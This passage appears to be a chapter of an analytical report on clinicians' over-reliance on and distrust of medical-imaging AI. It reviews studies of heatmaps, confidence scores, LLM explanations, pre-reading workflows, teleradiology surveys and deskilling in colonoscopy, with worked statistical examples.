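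Explanations can prevent over-reliance only if those for wrong answers look different from those for right ones. The tool described earlier gives 140 alerts on 1,000 head scans, of which 45 are real bleeds and 95 are false alarms. Suppose each alert comes with a heatmap, a coloured overlay, and radiologists find it convincing for 80% of the real bleeds and 40% of the false alarms. Of the 74 alerts with a convincing heatmap, 36 are real, or nearly half. Of the other 66, only 9 are real. But if the heatmap is also convincing for 80% of the false alarms, a convincing one leaves the chance of a bleed unchanged at 32%, although the radiologist may feel much surer.

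### How software makes a heatmap

One common method is Grad-CAM. A neural network passes an image through many filters, each of which responds to some pattern, such as a sharp edge. Near the end, each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the network's score for a diagnosis would rise if a filter's response rose slightly, and uses the average over the grid as that filter's weight. The heat in each square of the grid is then

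heat = weight 1 × response 1 + weight 2 × response 2 + …

with negative totals set to zero. Suppose there are two filters, with weights of 0.8 and −0.3. A square where they respond with 5 and 1 has a heat of 3.7. A square where they respond with 1 and 4 comes to −0.4, which becomes 0. The software stretches the grid over the image and colours the hottest squares red.

A heatmap is less precise than it looks. If its grid has 7 squares on each side and the chest X-ray is 35 cm wide, each square is 5 cm wide. The colours are also usually relative to the rest of the same image. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* rescaled its heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, so the hottest square is red even on a scan that the network scores as almost certainly normal.

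Pesapane tells his trainees that a heatmap shows where the software found something, not why, and that they should treat it as a prompt to look again. A red patch over a lung nodule might come from the nodule or from a rib that crosses it. The map and the answer come from the same calculation, so a network that misses a tumour will usually leave it uncoloured. Heatmaps are therefore least useful for missed cancers, which are the errors doctors find hardest to catch. To reduce those misses, the 2026 eye-tracking study recommends that vendors set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, according to AuntMinnie, because readers may dismiss the resulting false alarms.

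### What a similar case or a percentage can tell a doctor

Other systems explain a result by showing an earlier case. The network reduces each image to a list of numbers and finds stored examples with similar lists. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, radiologists saw the matched examples along with scores for how much each had contributed to the result. A radiologist can judge whether two lumps look alike more easily than she can interpret a patch of colour. But she can't tell from one matching case of pneumonia how many equally similar patients didn't have it. A count would be much more informative, for example that 30 of the 50 closest cases had pneumonia.

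Showing the software's confidence is another popular proposal, and Dratsch and colleagues recommended it after their experiment with wrong advice, according to RSNA. A confidence score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the scans that score 80% turn out to show the disease. Pesapane warns that many products' scores are not probabilities, so an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

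Even a calibrated confidence score can be wrong for a different group of patients. Suppose half the mammograms in a developer's collection show cancer, and a score of 80% is correct there. The odds of cancer at that score are 4 to 1, so women with cancer are four times as likely as healthy women to have a mammogram with that score. At a screening clinic where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the odds start at 5 to 995, and multiplying by 4 gives 20 to 995, so the correct score is about 2%. The software would still rank the clinic's mammograms in the same order of suspicion, so its AUC would not reveal the problem.

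Differences in how staff take the images can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who scanned. Part of that range is chance, since each person scanned only five patients, but a confidence score calibrated on experts' images could be far too high for a beginner's.

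### Boxes that made doctors agree faster

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, which RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray. The table gives the share of diagnoses that were correct:

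| | With boxes | With a similar case |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians agreed with the AI more quickly when shown boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. This trust did little measurable harm in the experiment, since the difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. With the AI right on three-quarters of the cases, overall accuracy was about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with similar cases. A physician who copied every suggestion would have scored 75%, so the boxes hardly helped physicians do better than the AI.

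The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes cause more over-reliance than advice alone. The boxes were also better than most software could produce, because three radiologists had drawn them.

The system also displayed a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, radiologists benefited more from boxes than from similar cases only if the stated confidence was low, while the other physicians did so only if it was high. The radiologists may have used the boxes to check doubtful advice, and the other physicians may have used them to support advice that already seemed strong. However, the researchers chose the confidence figures at random, so the experiment doesn't show what physicians would do with figures that reflected how likely the advice was to be right.

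Physicians who are not radiologists may benefit most when the software is right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which marks on the image clearly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians but improved that of radiologists only slightly.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure from their notes and chest X-rays. One group saw the AI's advice with heatmaps explaining it, and another saw the advice alone. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. For some cases the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that suggested pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage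 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them.

That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2. Heatmaps might offer some protection, but far too little to undo the damage. The result is discouraging because these heatmaps gave participants a reason to doubt the advice by highlighting parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, and most participants still didn't reject it. Radiologists might have done better, since they know which parts of an X-ray matter for each disease.

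### Why a mammography experiment found the opposite

In a 2026 experiment by Pesapane's group, heatmaps seemed to cut over-reliance in half. AuntMinnieEurope reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. In half of these cases the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding, and in the other half only after recording a first opinion. The table shows how often the radiologists went along with the altered advice:

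| | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer came first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Radiologist's reading came first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The order of the rounds could explain some of this improvement. The radiologists always used the heatmaps last, after reading every mammogram twice and spending a whole round with software that gave odd recommendations almost a third of the time. They may have become more sceptical of it. A second round with AI alone would have shown how much their answers changed without heatmaps. An older study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, included a similar check. Its four radiologists classified the same 200 images twice without AI, six weeks apart, before the researchers introduced the software.

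A bigger problem is that the heatmaps may have revealed which recommendations were false. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the recommendations but mentions none to the heatmaps. If the researchers left the heatmaps unchanged, each one still matched the software's original answer. For example, if the software rated a mass as suspicious and marked it with a compact red patch, and the researchers then lowered the rating by one category, the radiologist would see a reassuring rating beside a heatmap that highlights the mass, and would have good reason to doubt the rating. Genuine errors don't come with this clue, because the network that underrates the mass also produces the heatmap. In Jabbour's experiment, the heatmaps matched the biased advice, and they made little difference.

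The size of the effect is also uncertain. After statistical adjustment, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following altered advice by 0.56 when the AI's answer came first. Starting from 36.1%, that would mean a fall to about 24%, rather than to the raw figure of 17.8%. Some of the radiologists counted as following the advice may also have reached the same rating on their own, since radiologists often disagree by one category.

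The least experienced radiologists followed altered advice in 41.7% of the AI-first cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. With two radiologists in each group, these figures probably represent 25 and 18 readings out of 60, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Pesapane's team advises caution about these subgroups and presents the study as showing that heatmaps can change the bias, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening. Researchers would need to test that effect again with genuine software errors and a random order before hospitals could rely on heatmaps as a safeguard.

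### When the software writes out its reasons

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can explain a diagnosis in sentences. A doctor can check these against the scan and the patient's history more easily than she can check a patch of colour, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis sound right.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from OpenAI's GPT-4: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or an answer that set out the model's reasoning step by step.

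| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for its top choice | 2.5 points (could be chance) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the radiologists did better because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It got 16 of 20 cases right that way and 15 with short answers, and the radiologists' gains follow the same order as the model's accuracy. One extra correct answer in 20 could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, but only if everyone who would otherwise have been wrong accepted it.

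The radiologists did 7.2 points better with the reasoning than with the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), so the model's extra accuracy could explain much of the difference. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. A cleaner test would give every radiologist the same diagnoses and show the reasoning to only half of them.

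Song and colleagues studied what happens when the reasoning is good but the diagnosis is wrong. In their experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026), 10 readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. In one setup, GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, the older GPT-4o interpreted the images itself and was right 27% of the time.

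Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). In one case, the model misidentified a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung's lining as a synovial sarcoma. Its explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection that three of the five readers had missed, and all five then diagnosed it correctly.

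Whether persuasive explanations help on balance depends on how often the model is right. Suppose readers would otherwise reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. The odds ratios imply that, with these explanations, they would reject about 25% of the correct ones and accept about 42% of the wrong ones. Over 100 cases with the more accurate model, they would accept between three and four more correct suggestions and about three more wrong ones, so the effects nearly cancel out. With the less accurate model, they would accept about one more correct suggestion and nine more wrong ones.

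More expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). This is encouraging for radiologists who use these tools in their own specialty, but less so for hospitals that hope a language model can make up for expertise their staff lack. The more accurate model in this study also needed a radiologist to describe the images.

Some newer systems let doctors check the AI's sources as well as its reasoning. "Agentic" AI can search medical guidelines, run a calculator or use an image analysis program while it works on a case, and show the doctor each step. In the preprint *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without these tools on 315 cases that involved images. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited research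 or guidelines.

However, that version gave the right answer in only 110 cases (35%), so its answer was wrong in at least 155 of the 265 cases where the physicians preferred its reasoning. They may have thought it was merely the better of two poor arguments, but visible searches and citations didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In 15 of the 50 cases where the physicians rejected the reasoning, they did so because the model had misapplied the evidence it found.

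Yan and colleagues report that physicians over-relied on wrong answers in 23.9% of cases with the tools and 27.4% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians ranked the answers of three models, and the researchers counted a top ranking for a wrong answer as over-reliance. But if all three answers were wrong, one of them might still come first. The physicians also made no diagnosis of their own that could change, so the study didn't measure reliance in the usual sense. The researchers counted a correct answer as "distrusted" even if it came second to another correct answer. That probably explains much of the study's largest difference, in which physicians distrusted 53% of the correct answers from the version without tools but only about 5% from the version with them.

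### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

If explanations don't reliably expose errors, a hospital could instead protect radiologists' judgement by having them read each scan before they see the AI's answer. Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection, but his group's experiment gives it little support. Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed altered advice in 33.9% of cases when they had read the mammogram first and 36.1% when they had not.

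The 33.9% figure is the clearer sign of influence, because a radiologist who records a correct reading and then changes it to match the AI has almost certainly been swayed by it. These radiologists may have been unusually willing to give up correct readings because the wrong advice was only one category away from the original. Radiologists might be more likely to keep their first reading if the AI called an obvious cancer normal.

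Reading the images before seeing the AI's output also leaves a record of each time clinicians change their minds, even if it doesn't stop them from doing so. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends using these records to count how often a correct decision became incorrect, as well as how often the AI corrected a mistake.

A hospital can detect over-reliance more easily if it saves radiologists' first readings, made before they see the AI's result, as well as their final reports. Suppose 500 of 10,000 head scans show bleeding, and a tool with 90% sensitivity misses 50 of them. Radiologists reading alone would find 40 of those 50, but they drop 10 after seeing that the AI found nothing. With only the final reports, the hospital sees 30 bleeds that the radiologists found and the AI missed, which suggests that the radiologists are judging the scans independently. With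 the first readings as well, it can also see the 10 bleeds they found and then dropped.

A hospital could use such a record for teaching. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the software or its result overrides theirs, and his group recommends training based on these disagreements. This should help radiologists learn where a tool fails on their own patients, but the group did not test it. The training also depends on someone finding out which reading was right. If a department reviews only the cases that radiologists remember as AI mistakes, its doctors will learn to distrust the tool and won't learn about the times they wrongly overruled it.

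### A display with a zone for uncertain cases

Another approach is to tell radiologists when to ignore the AI. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues presented a display that does this at RSNA's annual conference in December 2026. It sorts the AI's results into three zones (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*). Positive results are considered reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and negative results are considered reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should rely on their own assessment. Unlike the thresholds that allocate cases between doctors and software, the zones only advise the radiologist, who still reads every mammogram.

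Hall reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with the display (the article's summary gives 93%), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 94.6% with the display, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% for unassisted reading. This value would be above 99% for almost any reader in ordinary screening, so the test must have included a very high proportion of cancers.

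It is unclear from Hall's account whether the 95% is the sensitivity of radiologists who used the display or of the AI alone when it was confident. If it is the AI's, the overall sensitivity could be much lower. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI places 60 of them in its two confident zones, where it correctly identifies 57, or 95%. If radiologists find 62% of the other 40, as they did unassisted, they will find about 25. That makes about 82 of the 100 cancers, even if radiologists accept every confident result. The true figure might be lower, because the cases that make the AI uncertain are often hard for radiologists too.

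If the 95% does describe radiologists, they detected an additional third of all the cancers, while neither their specificity nor their AUC changed significantly. An increase in sensitivity that large, at a similar specificity, should raise the AUC substantially. The most likely explanation is that the study was small, but Hall doesn't report how many readers or mammograms it included. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed, along with validation in more diverse screening populations.

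None of these figures measures over-reliance directly. To measure it, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists follow the AI's wrong results with and without the display. The display can help only with errors that fall in the uncertain zone. If the AI misses 10 cancers and places 6 in that zone, radiologists get a warning to judge those 6 for themselves. The other 4 are labeled as reliable negatives, and radiologists may search those mammograms less carefully than they would without a label.

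## What happens when a tool is in daily use before its users trust it

A tool can stay in daily use without earning much trust, although people who favour early use expect doctors to learn to trust a good tool by working with it. Whether patients benefit depends largely on what doctors do when they disagree with the tool.

### A brain-bleed detector that few users believed

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a national American teleradiology practice, where doctors read scans from other sites. While reading CT scans of the head, they could see the output of CINA, an FDA-cleared program that marks suspected bleeding. The table gives the number who agreed or strongly agreed with nine of the survey's 15 statements:

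| Statement | Agreed (of 65) |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my reading | 33 (50.8%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) |
| It rarely misses clinically important bleeds | 28 (43.1%) |
| It correctly identifies most bleeds | 21 (32.3%) |
| False alerts are rare enough to be acceptable | 12 (18.5%) |
| It has reduced my reading time | 7 (10.8%) |
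| It makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35.4%) |
| It has improved patients' care | 13 (20.0%) |
| I would recommend that we keep using it | 19 (29.2%) |

Some of the others gave neutral answers rather than disagreeing. Del Gaizo and colleagues don't report how many radiologists they invited, and those who were annoyed with the program may have been more likely to reply.

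Radiologists complained most about false alerts, which they raised in 22 comments and often blamed on harmless calcium deposits or streaks on the image. In seven comments, they said the AI's result was late or missing when they needed it. One radiologist wrote "Please remove AI completely", while another thought the tool was great.

### Why agreement alone adds little

A second opinion can improve a diagnosis only if it sometimes changes it. In the earlier example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity checks 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show bleeding. Suppose a radiologist reading alone finds 47 of the 50 bleeds and raises no false alarms, and that the tool flags two of the three she misses:

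| | AI flags the scan | AI does not flag the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist sees a bleed | 43 scans, all with bleeds | 4 scans, all with bleeds |
| Radiologist sees no bleed | 97 scans, 2 with bleeds | 856 scans, 1 with a bleed |

The radiologist and the tool agree on 899 scans. When neither finds anything, the chance of a bleed falls from 0.3% to 0.1%, which is reassuring, but she was going to call those scans clear anyway. The tool's only safety benefit comes from two bleeds among the 97 scans that it flagged and she thought were clear. If she dismisses all 97 flags, she finds the same 47 bleeds she would have found without the tool the hospital paid for.

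However, she is right not to believe those flags. Only about one in 49 (2%) is correct, compared with 32% of all the tool's alerts. The rate is lower because most of the correct alerts are for bleeds she has already seen. The two radiologists in the survey who trusted conflicting results may have been the ones with poor judgement.

The radiologist should look again at a flagged scan without assuming the flag is right. A flag raises the chance of a bleed about sevenfold, from 0.3% to 2.1%. If a second look takes 30 seconds, checking all 97 flagged scans takes about 49 minutes and finds up to two bleeds, which most hospitals would consider worthwhile. The 3.1% figure doesn't mean the program was useless, because radiologists can distrust a flag and still check it. That may be why 23 of the 65 thought it made them less likely to overlook a bleed.

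It is hard to keep checking carefully when nearly every flag is wrong. In this example, there is about a one in three chance that none of the next 50 conflicting flags marks a real bleed. A stricter threshold might not help much. If it halved the false alerts but also missed one of the two extra bleeds, a conflicting flag would be no more likely to be right.

The example also suggests why experts might find such a tool less useful. A specialist who would miss one bleed instead of three has less to gain from the tool but gets the same 95 false alerts. In the survey, 12 of 23 neuroradiologists thought the time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of 42 other radiologists. Del Gaizo and colleagues had planned this as their main question, but the groups were small and they advise caution about the difference.

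Other tools are right much more often when they disagree with the radiologist. In the Northwell aneurysm study, more than half of the program's extra flags were correct. Radiologists who treated that program like the bleed detector in the example would miss many aneurysms. A hospital can run a tool in shadow mode to measure how often it is right when it disagrees with radiologists, and that figure would help them more than the tool's overall accuracy.

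### What breast radiologists expected and what they got

Mammography software seems to have disappointed many of its users too. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a 2026 survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, led by Azadeh Elmi. About 47% had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer, and another 11.2% planned to. The survey compared the benefits that users reported with those that non-users expected:

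| | Non-users who expected it | Users who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer women recalled | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Fewer biopsies | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Less burnout | 56.0% | 29.4% |

The two columns describe different people, so they don't show that anyone became disillusioned. Users also can't easily tell whether their recall rate has changed. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year with a 10% recall rate recalls about 200 women, give or take 13 by chance. If AI reduced her rate to 9%, she would recall about 180 and could easily mistake the drop for normal variation. Her opinion about burnout is probably more reliable.

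The non-users may also have expected the wrong benefit. In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those not using it but recalled about as many women. A clinic that bought equally good software to reduce recalls would be disappointed, even though its patients might benefit. However, American clinics recall far more women than European ones, so they may have more room to reduce recalls.

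The sample may not be representative. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026) reports that 162 of the same society's 2,264 members (7.2%) replied to a survey in May 2024. If the society was about the same size during the newer survey, fewer than one in ten members took part in it.

Other surveys suggest modest benefits. Issue Number One, a student news site, reports that in a 2024 American College of Radiology survey, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said that overall accuracy met their expectations. It also quotes Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist and self-described AI optimist, as saying that he has to make more decisions every day because of AI. Health Imaging's *Skepticism and optimism* reports that only about a third of the AI users in a survey of over 230 radiologists considered AI's contribution decisive.

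Distrust doesn't necessarily keep a tool out of a clinic. Breast radiologists in Elmi's survey mentioned cost more often than any other barrier to adoption (53.3%), so some clinics may buy a tool because they can afford it, before its users are convinced that it works.

### What radiologists did when the software disagreed

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines what radiologists do with results they can't explain. The researchers spent ten months in a large American teaching hospital, beginning in January 2019. They observed 40 radiologists in three departments for over 500 hours and took notes on more than 1,000 cases.

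Each department had its own AI tool. Radiologists formed an opinion first and then opened the AI's result, which usually differed from theirs and came with no explanation. They responded in very different ways:

| | Chest CT | Mammograms | Children's hand X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Marked possible lung nodules | Marked possible cancers | Estimated the maturity of the bones ("bone age") |
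| What radiologists did when they disagreed | Investigated the marked area and regularly changed their reading | Looked briefly and usually dismissed the mark | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their reading |
| What they could check | Many thin slices, with adjustable contrast and different views | Flat and layered views of each breast | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images |

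One chest radiologist was puzzled when the software marked three places where he had seen no nodule. He examined each area on the CT, rejected one mark and added the other two to his findings as nodules. Another recognised two marks as normal bits of bone that stick out from the chest and can look like nodules. Radiologists felt more confident after such checks, even when they overruled the software. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation".

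Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Chest radiologists worried about overlooking nodules, and the tool helped them avoid that. CT also gave them plenty of information to check the tool's marks against. Breast radiologists had little time, as each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. Neither general attitudes to AI nor seniority explains the difference, since all three departments were positive about new technology and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

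The harder task for breast radiologists was deciding whether an abnormality they had already seen was cancer, and an unexplained mark didn't help much with that. Radiologists who assessed bone age thought the task was fairly easy. They matched each X-ray to standards one year apart, so they didn't know what to make of an AI result such as 11 years and 8 months. Software could have shown which parts of the hand mattered most to the result, but the hospital's version did not.

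Each department had a different tool, disease and type of image, so the study can't show which difference mattered most. The chest software may have been better. The breast software seems to have been a later version of CAD, since Lebovitz and colleagues connect it to the research that led insurers to pay for such tools, and ignoring it may have done patients very little harm. Interrogating the AI seems a sensible habit, but the researchers didn't know which patients turned out to have cancer, so they couldn't test whether it made diagnoses more accurate.

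### How a distrusted tool can become unsafe

Using a tool without trusting it can lead to several kinds of unsafe behaviour. Researchers have documented some of them in radiology, but the link to patient harm is mostly an inference:

| Behaviour | Documented in radiology | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring alerts | Breast radiologists dismissed marks after a brief look | They missed cancers as a result |
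| Second-guessing | 20 of the 65 teleradiologists said frequent false alerts made them doubt their decisions | They changed correct readings |
| Complying without conviction | Radiologists opened AI results that they regularly disregarded | They sometimes follow results they don't believe |
| Accepting by habit | Radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's positive results over time | They had stopped checking carefully |
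| Using general chatbots without approval | None of these studies examined it | Doctors who find the official tool unhelpful turn to a chatbot |

Ignoring alerts can be a sign of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing too many false or unimportant ones. Del Gaizo and colleagues cite evidence of this from other parts of health care, but their own study measured radiologists' opinions of false alerts, not their responses to them. To demonstrate alert fatigue, researchers would have to show that radiologists become worse at acting on correct alerts as false ones accumulate.

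In the head scan example, a radiologist who gave only half of the 97 conflicting flags a proper second look would save about 25 minutes and, on average, miss one more bleed. The missed bleed would be hard to notice because her report on that patient would look like any other report of a normal scan.

The software helps partly by making radiologists second-guess their readings, since otherwise they wouldn't find the bleeds they overlooked. Second-guessing becomes a problem when false alerts lead them to order needless scans or ask colleagues about findings they had already judged correctly. In three comments, radiologists in the teleradiology practice mentioned extra consultations or doubts about their own readings. A radiologist in the bone age department wondered aloud whether she knew how to read bone ages, though she and her colleagues rarely changed their minds.

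When radiologists use a tool they don't trust, usage counts can also mislead the hospital. Lebovitz and colleagues saw radiologists in all three departments click to display the AI's results, so a count of clicks would have shown that everyone used the tools. One breast radiologist described the software as just another step in her work. The hospital would learn more from a record of radiologists' first and final readings.

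A worse kind of compliance is following the AI while believing it is wrong. About a third of the teleradiologists said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, which gives them a motive to follow it anyway. But very few trusted it over their own first impression, and neither study shows anyone signing a report they thought was wrong.

The best evidence that radiologists accept AI results out of habit comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, in which rejections of the tool's positive results fell sharply, though those radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right. Lebovitz and colleagues write that breast and bone age radiologists mostly either ignored the AI's results or accepted them blindly, but nearly all their examples are of radiologists ignoring them. A radiologist who is tired of investigating disagreements might start agreeing with the tool just to finish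 the case, but this too is an inference.

Unapproved chatbot use is the least certain route. A radiologist could easily use her own phone to describe a difficult scan to a general chatbot or upload the image. The AMA survey suggests that many physicians are used to asking AI medical questions, but it doesn't show how many use it for scans or without their hospital's permission.

A chatbot used without the hospital's knowledge is riskier than an approved tool that radiologists dislike, because the hospital can't check it. The chatbot may perform badly on the kind of image the radiologist gives it, as GPT-4o did on chest images in Song's experiment. Newer models may do much better, but the hospital would still have no record of what she asked or what the chatbot answered. She might also send a patient's private data to an outside company. Mosaic's draft reports are uncleared too, but its research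 protocol makes their use visible.

### Did only 6.2% look less closely?

Only four of the 65 teleradiologists (6.2%) agreed that they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly when the AI called it negative. With a sample this small, the true share in similar practices could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, even if everyone answered honestly. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that radiologists may be reluctant to admit to careless reading, and that their answers don't measure how they actually read scans.

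Experiments suggest a larger effect. In both Alberdi's CAD study and the 2026 eye-tracking study, readers did worse with the software than without it on the cancers it missed. A radiologist who searched as carefully as usual, but let the AI's result reassure her about something suspicious, could truthfully deny looking less closely. She might also not realise her behaviour had changed.

But there are good reasons to expect less over-reliance among the teleradiologists than in the experiments. The experiments used many more cancers and AI errors than doctors see in practice, and the teleradiologists had a poor opinion of their tool. Fewer than half agreed that it rarely missed important bleeds, so many may have had little faith in a negative result. The AI's result also sometimes arrived too late to affect the first reading. The true share is probably higher than 6.2%, but neither the survey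 nor the experiments show how much higher.

Radiologists' distrust may protect patients from the tool's misses while depriving them of its correct alerts. If an update greatly reduced the tool's false alerts, radiologists would see fewer obvious mistakes and might start to trust its negative results too, even if it missed as many bleeds as before.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who stop practising part of their job because software does it may get worse at doing it alone. This deskilling matters whenever the software fails or is switched off. Lebovitz and colleagues describe a chest radiologist who put a CT scan aside when the AI was unavailable, asked a technician for the missing results, and reluctantly wrote the report without them. She clearly valued the tool, but the episode doesn't show that she had become less skilled.

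The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark polyps on the live video. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked back at colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, reports that in colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

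All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to MDedge, so inexperience can't explain the fall. The researchers believe the doctors' behaviour had changed, but the study compared two periods, and other changes between them may have contributed. The researchers were surprised that the fall was greater at centres with higher initial rates, but this could be regression to the mean if chance had raised those initial rates.

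Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear change in skill at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
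|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors included a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a substantial loss of skill remains possible.

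The two studies also tested doctors at different stages of AI use. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Ordinary learning may also have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors, whose last period came on average 17 months after their first. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, fairly calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

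We can't tell from either result how much skill a radiologist would lose. A doctor doing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera and spot polyps as they pass, while a radiologist can go back to the same image as often as she likes. Dratsch and Taib tested how radiologists read with AI advice, not whether they read worse on their own after months of using it.

The loss would also be much harder to detect in breast screening. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland. To detect a proportionally similar fall in breast screening, from 5 cancers found per 1,000 mammograms to 4, they would need about 70,000 mammograms in each period, or 35 years' work for a radiologist who reads 2,000 a year. A more practical test would give radiologists the same set of confirmed cases before and after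 a year with AI, and compare them with radiologists who hadn't used it.

### Trainees who have never worked without AI

Trainees may never acquire the skills that experienced radiologists risk losing. Kay Wu calls this "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026), an essay on a blog run by RSNA's journals. If AI does the difficult parts of interpretation from the start, trainees get fewer chances to make mistakes and find out why they were wrong. Wu doesn't present data on how often this happens, and treats the effects of AI on trainees' accuracy and independence as questions for research.

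Early use of AI might also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors and found that those who first learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it. With only six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. Still, a mark on an overlooked polyp gives a beginner feedback, and a radiology trainee could learn from a correct mark on a scan in the same way.

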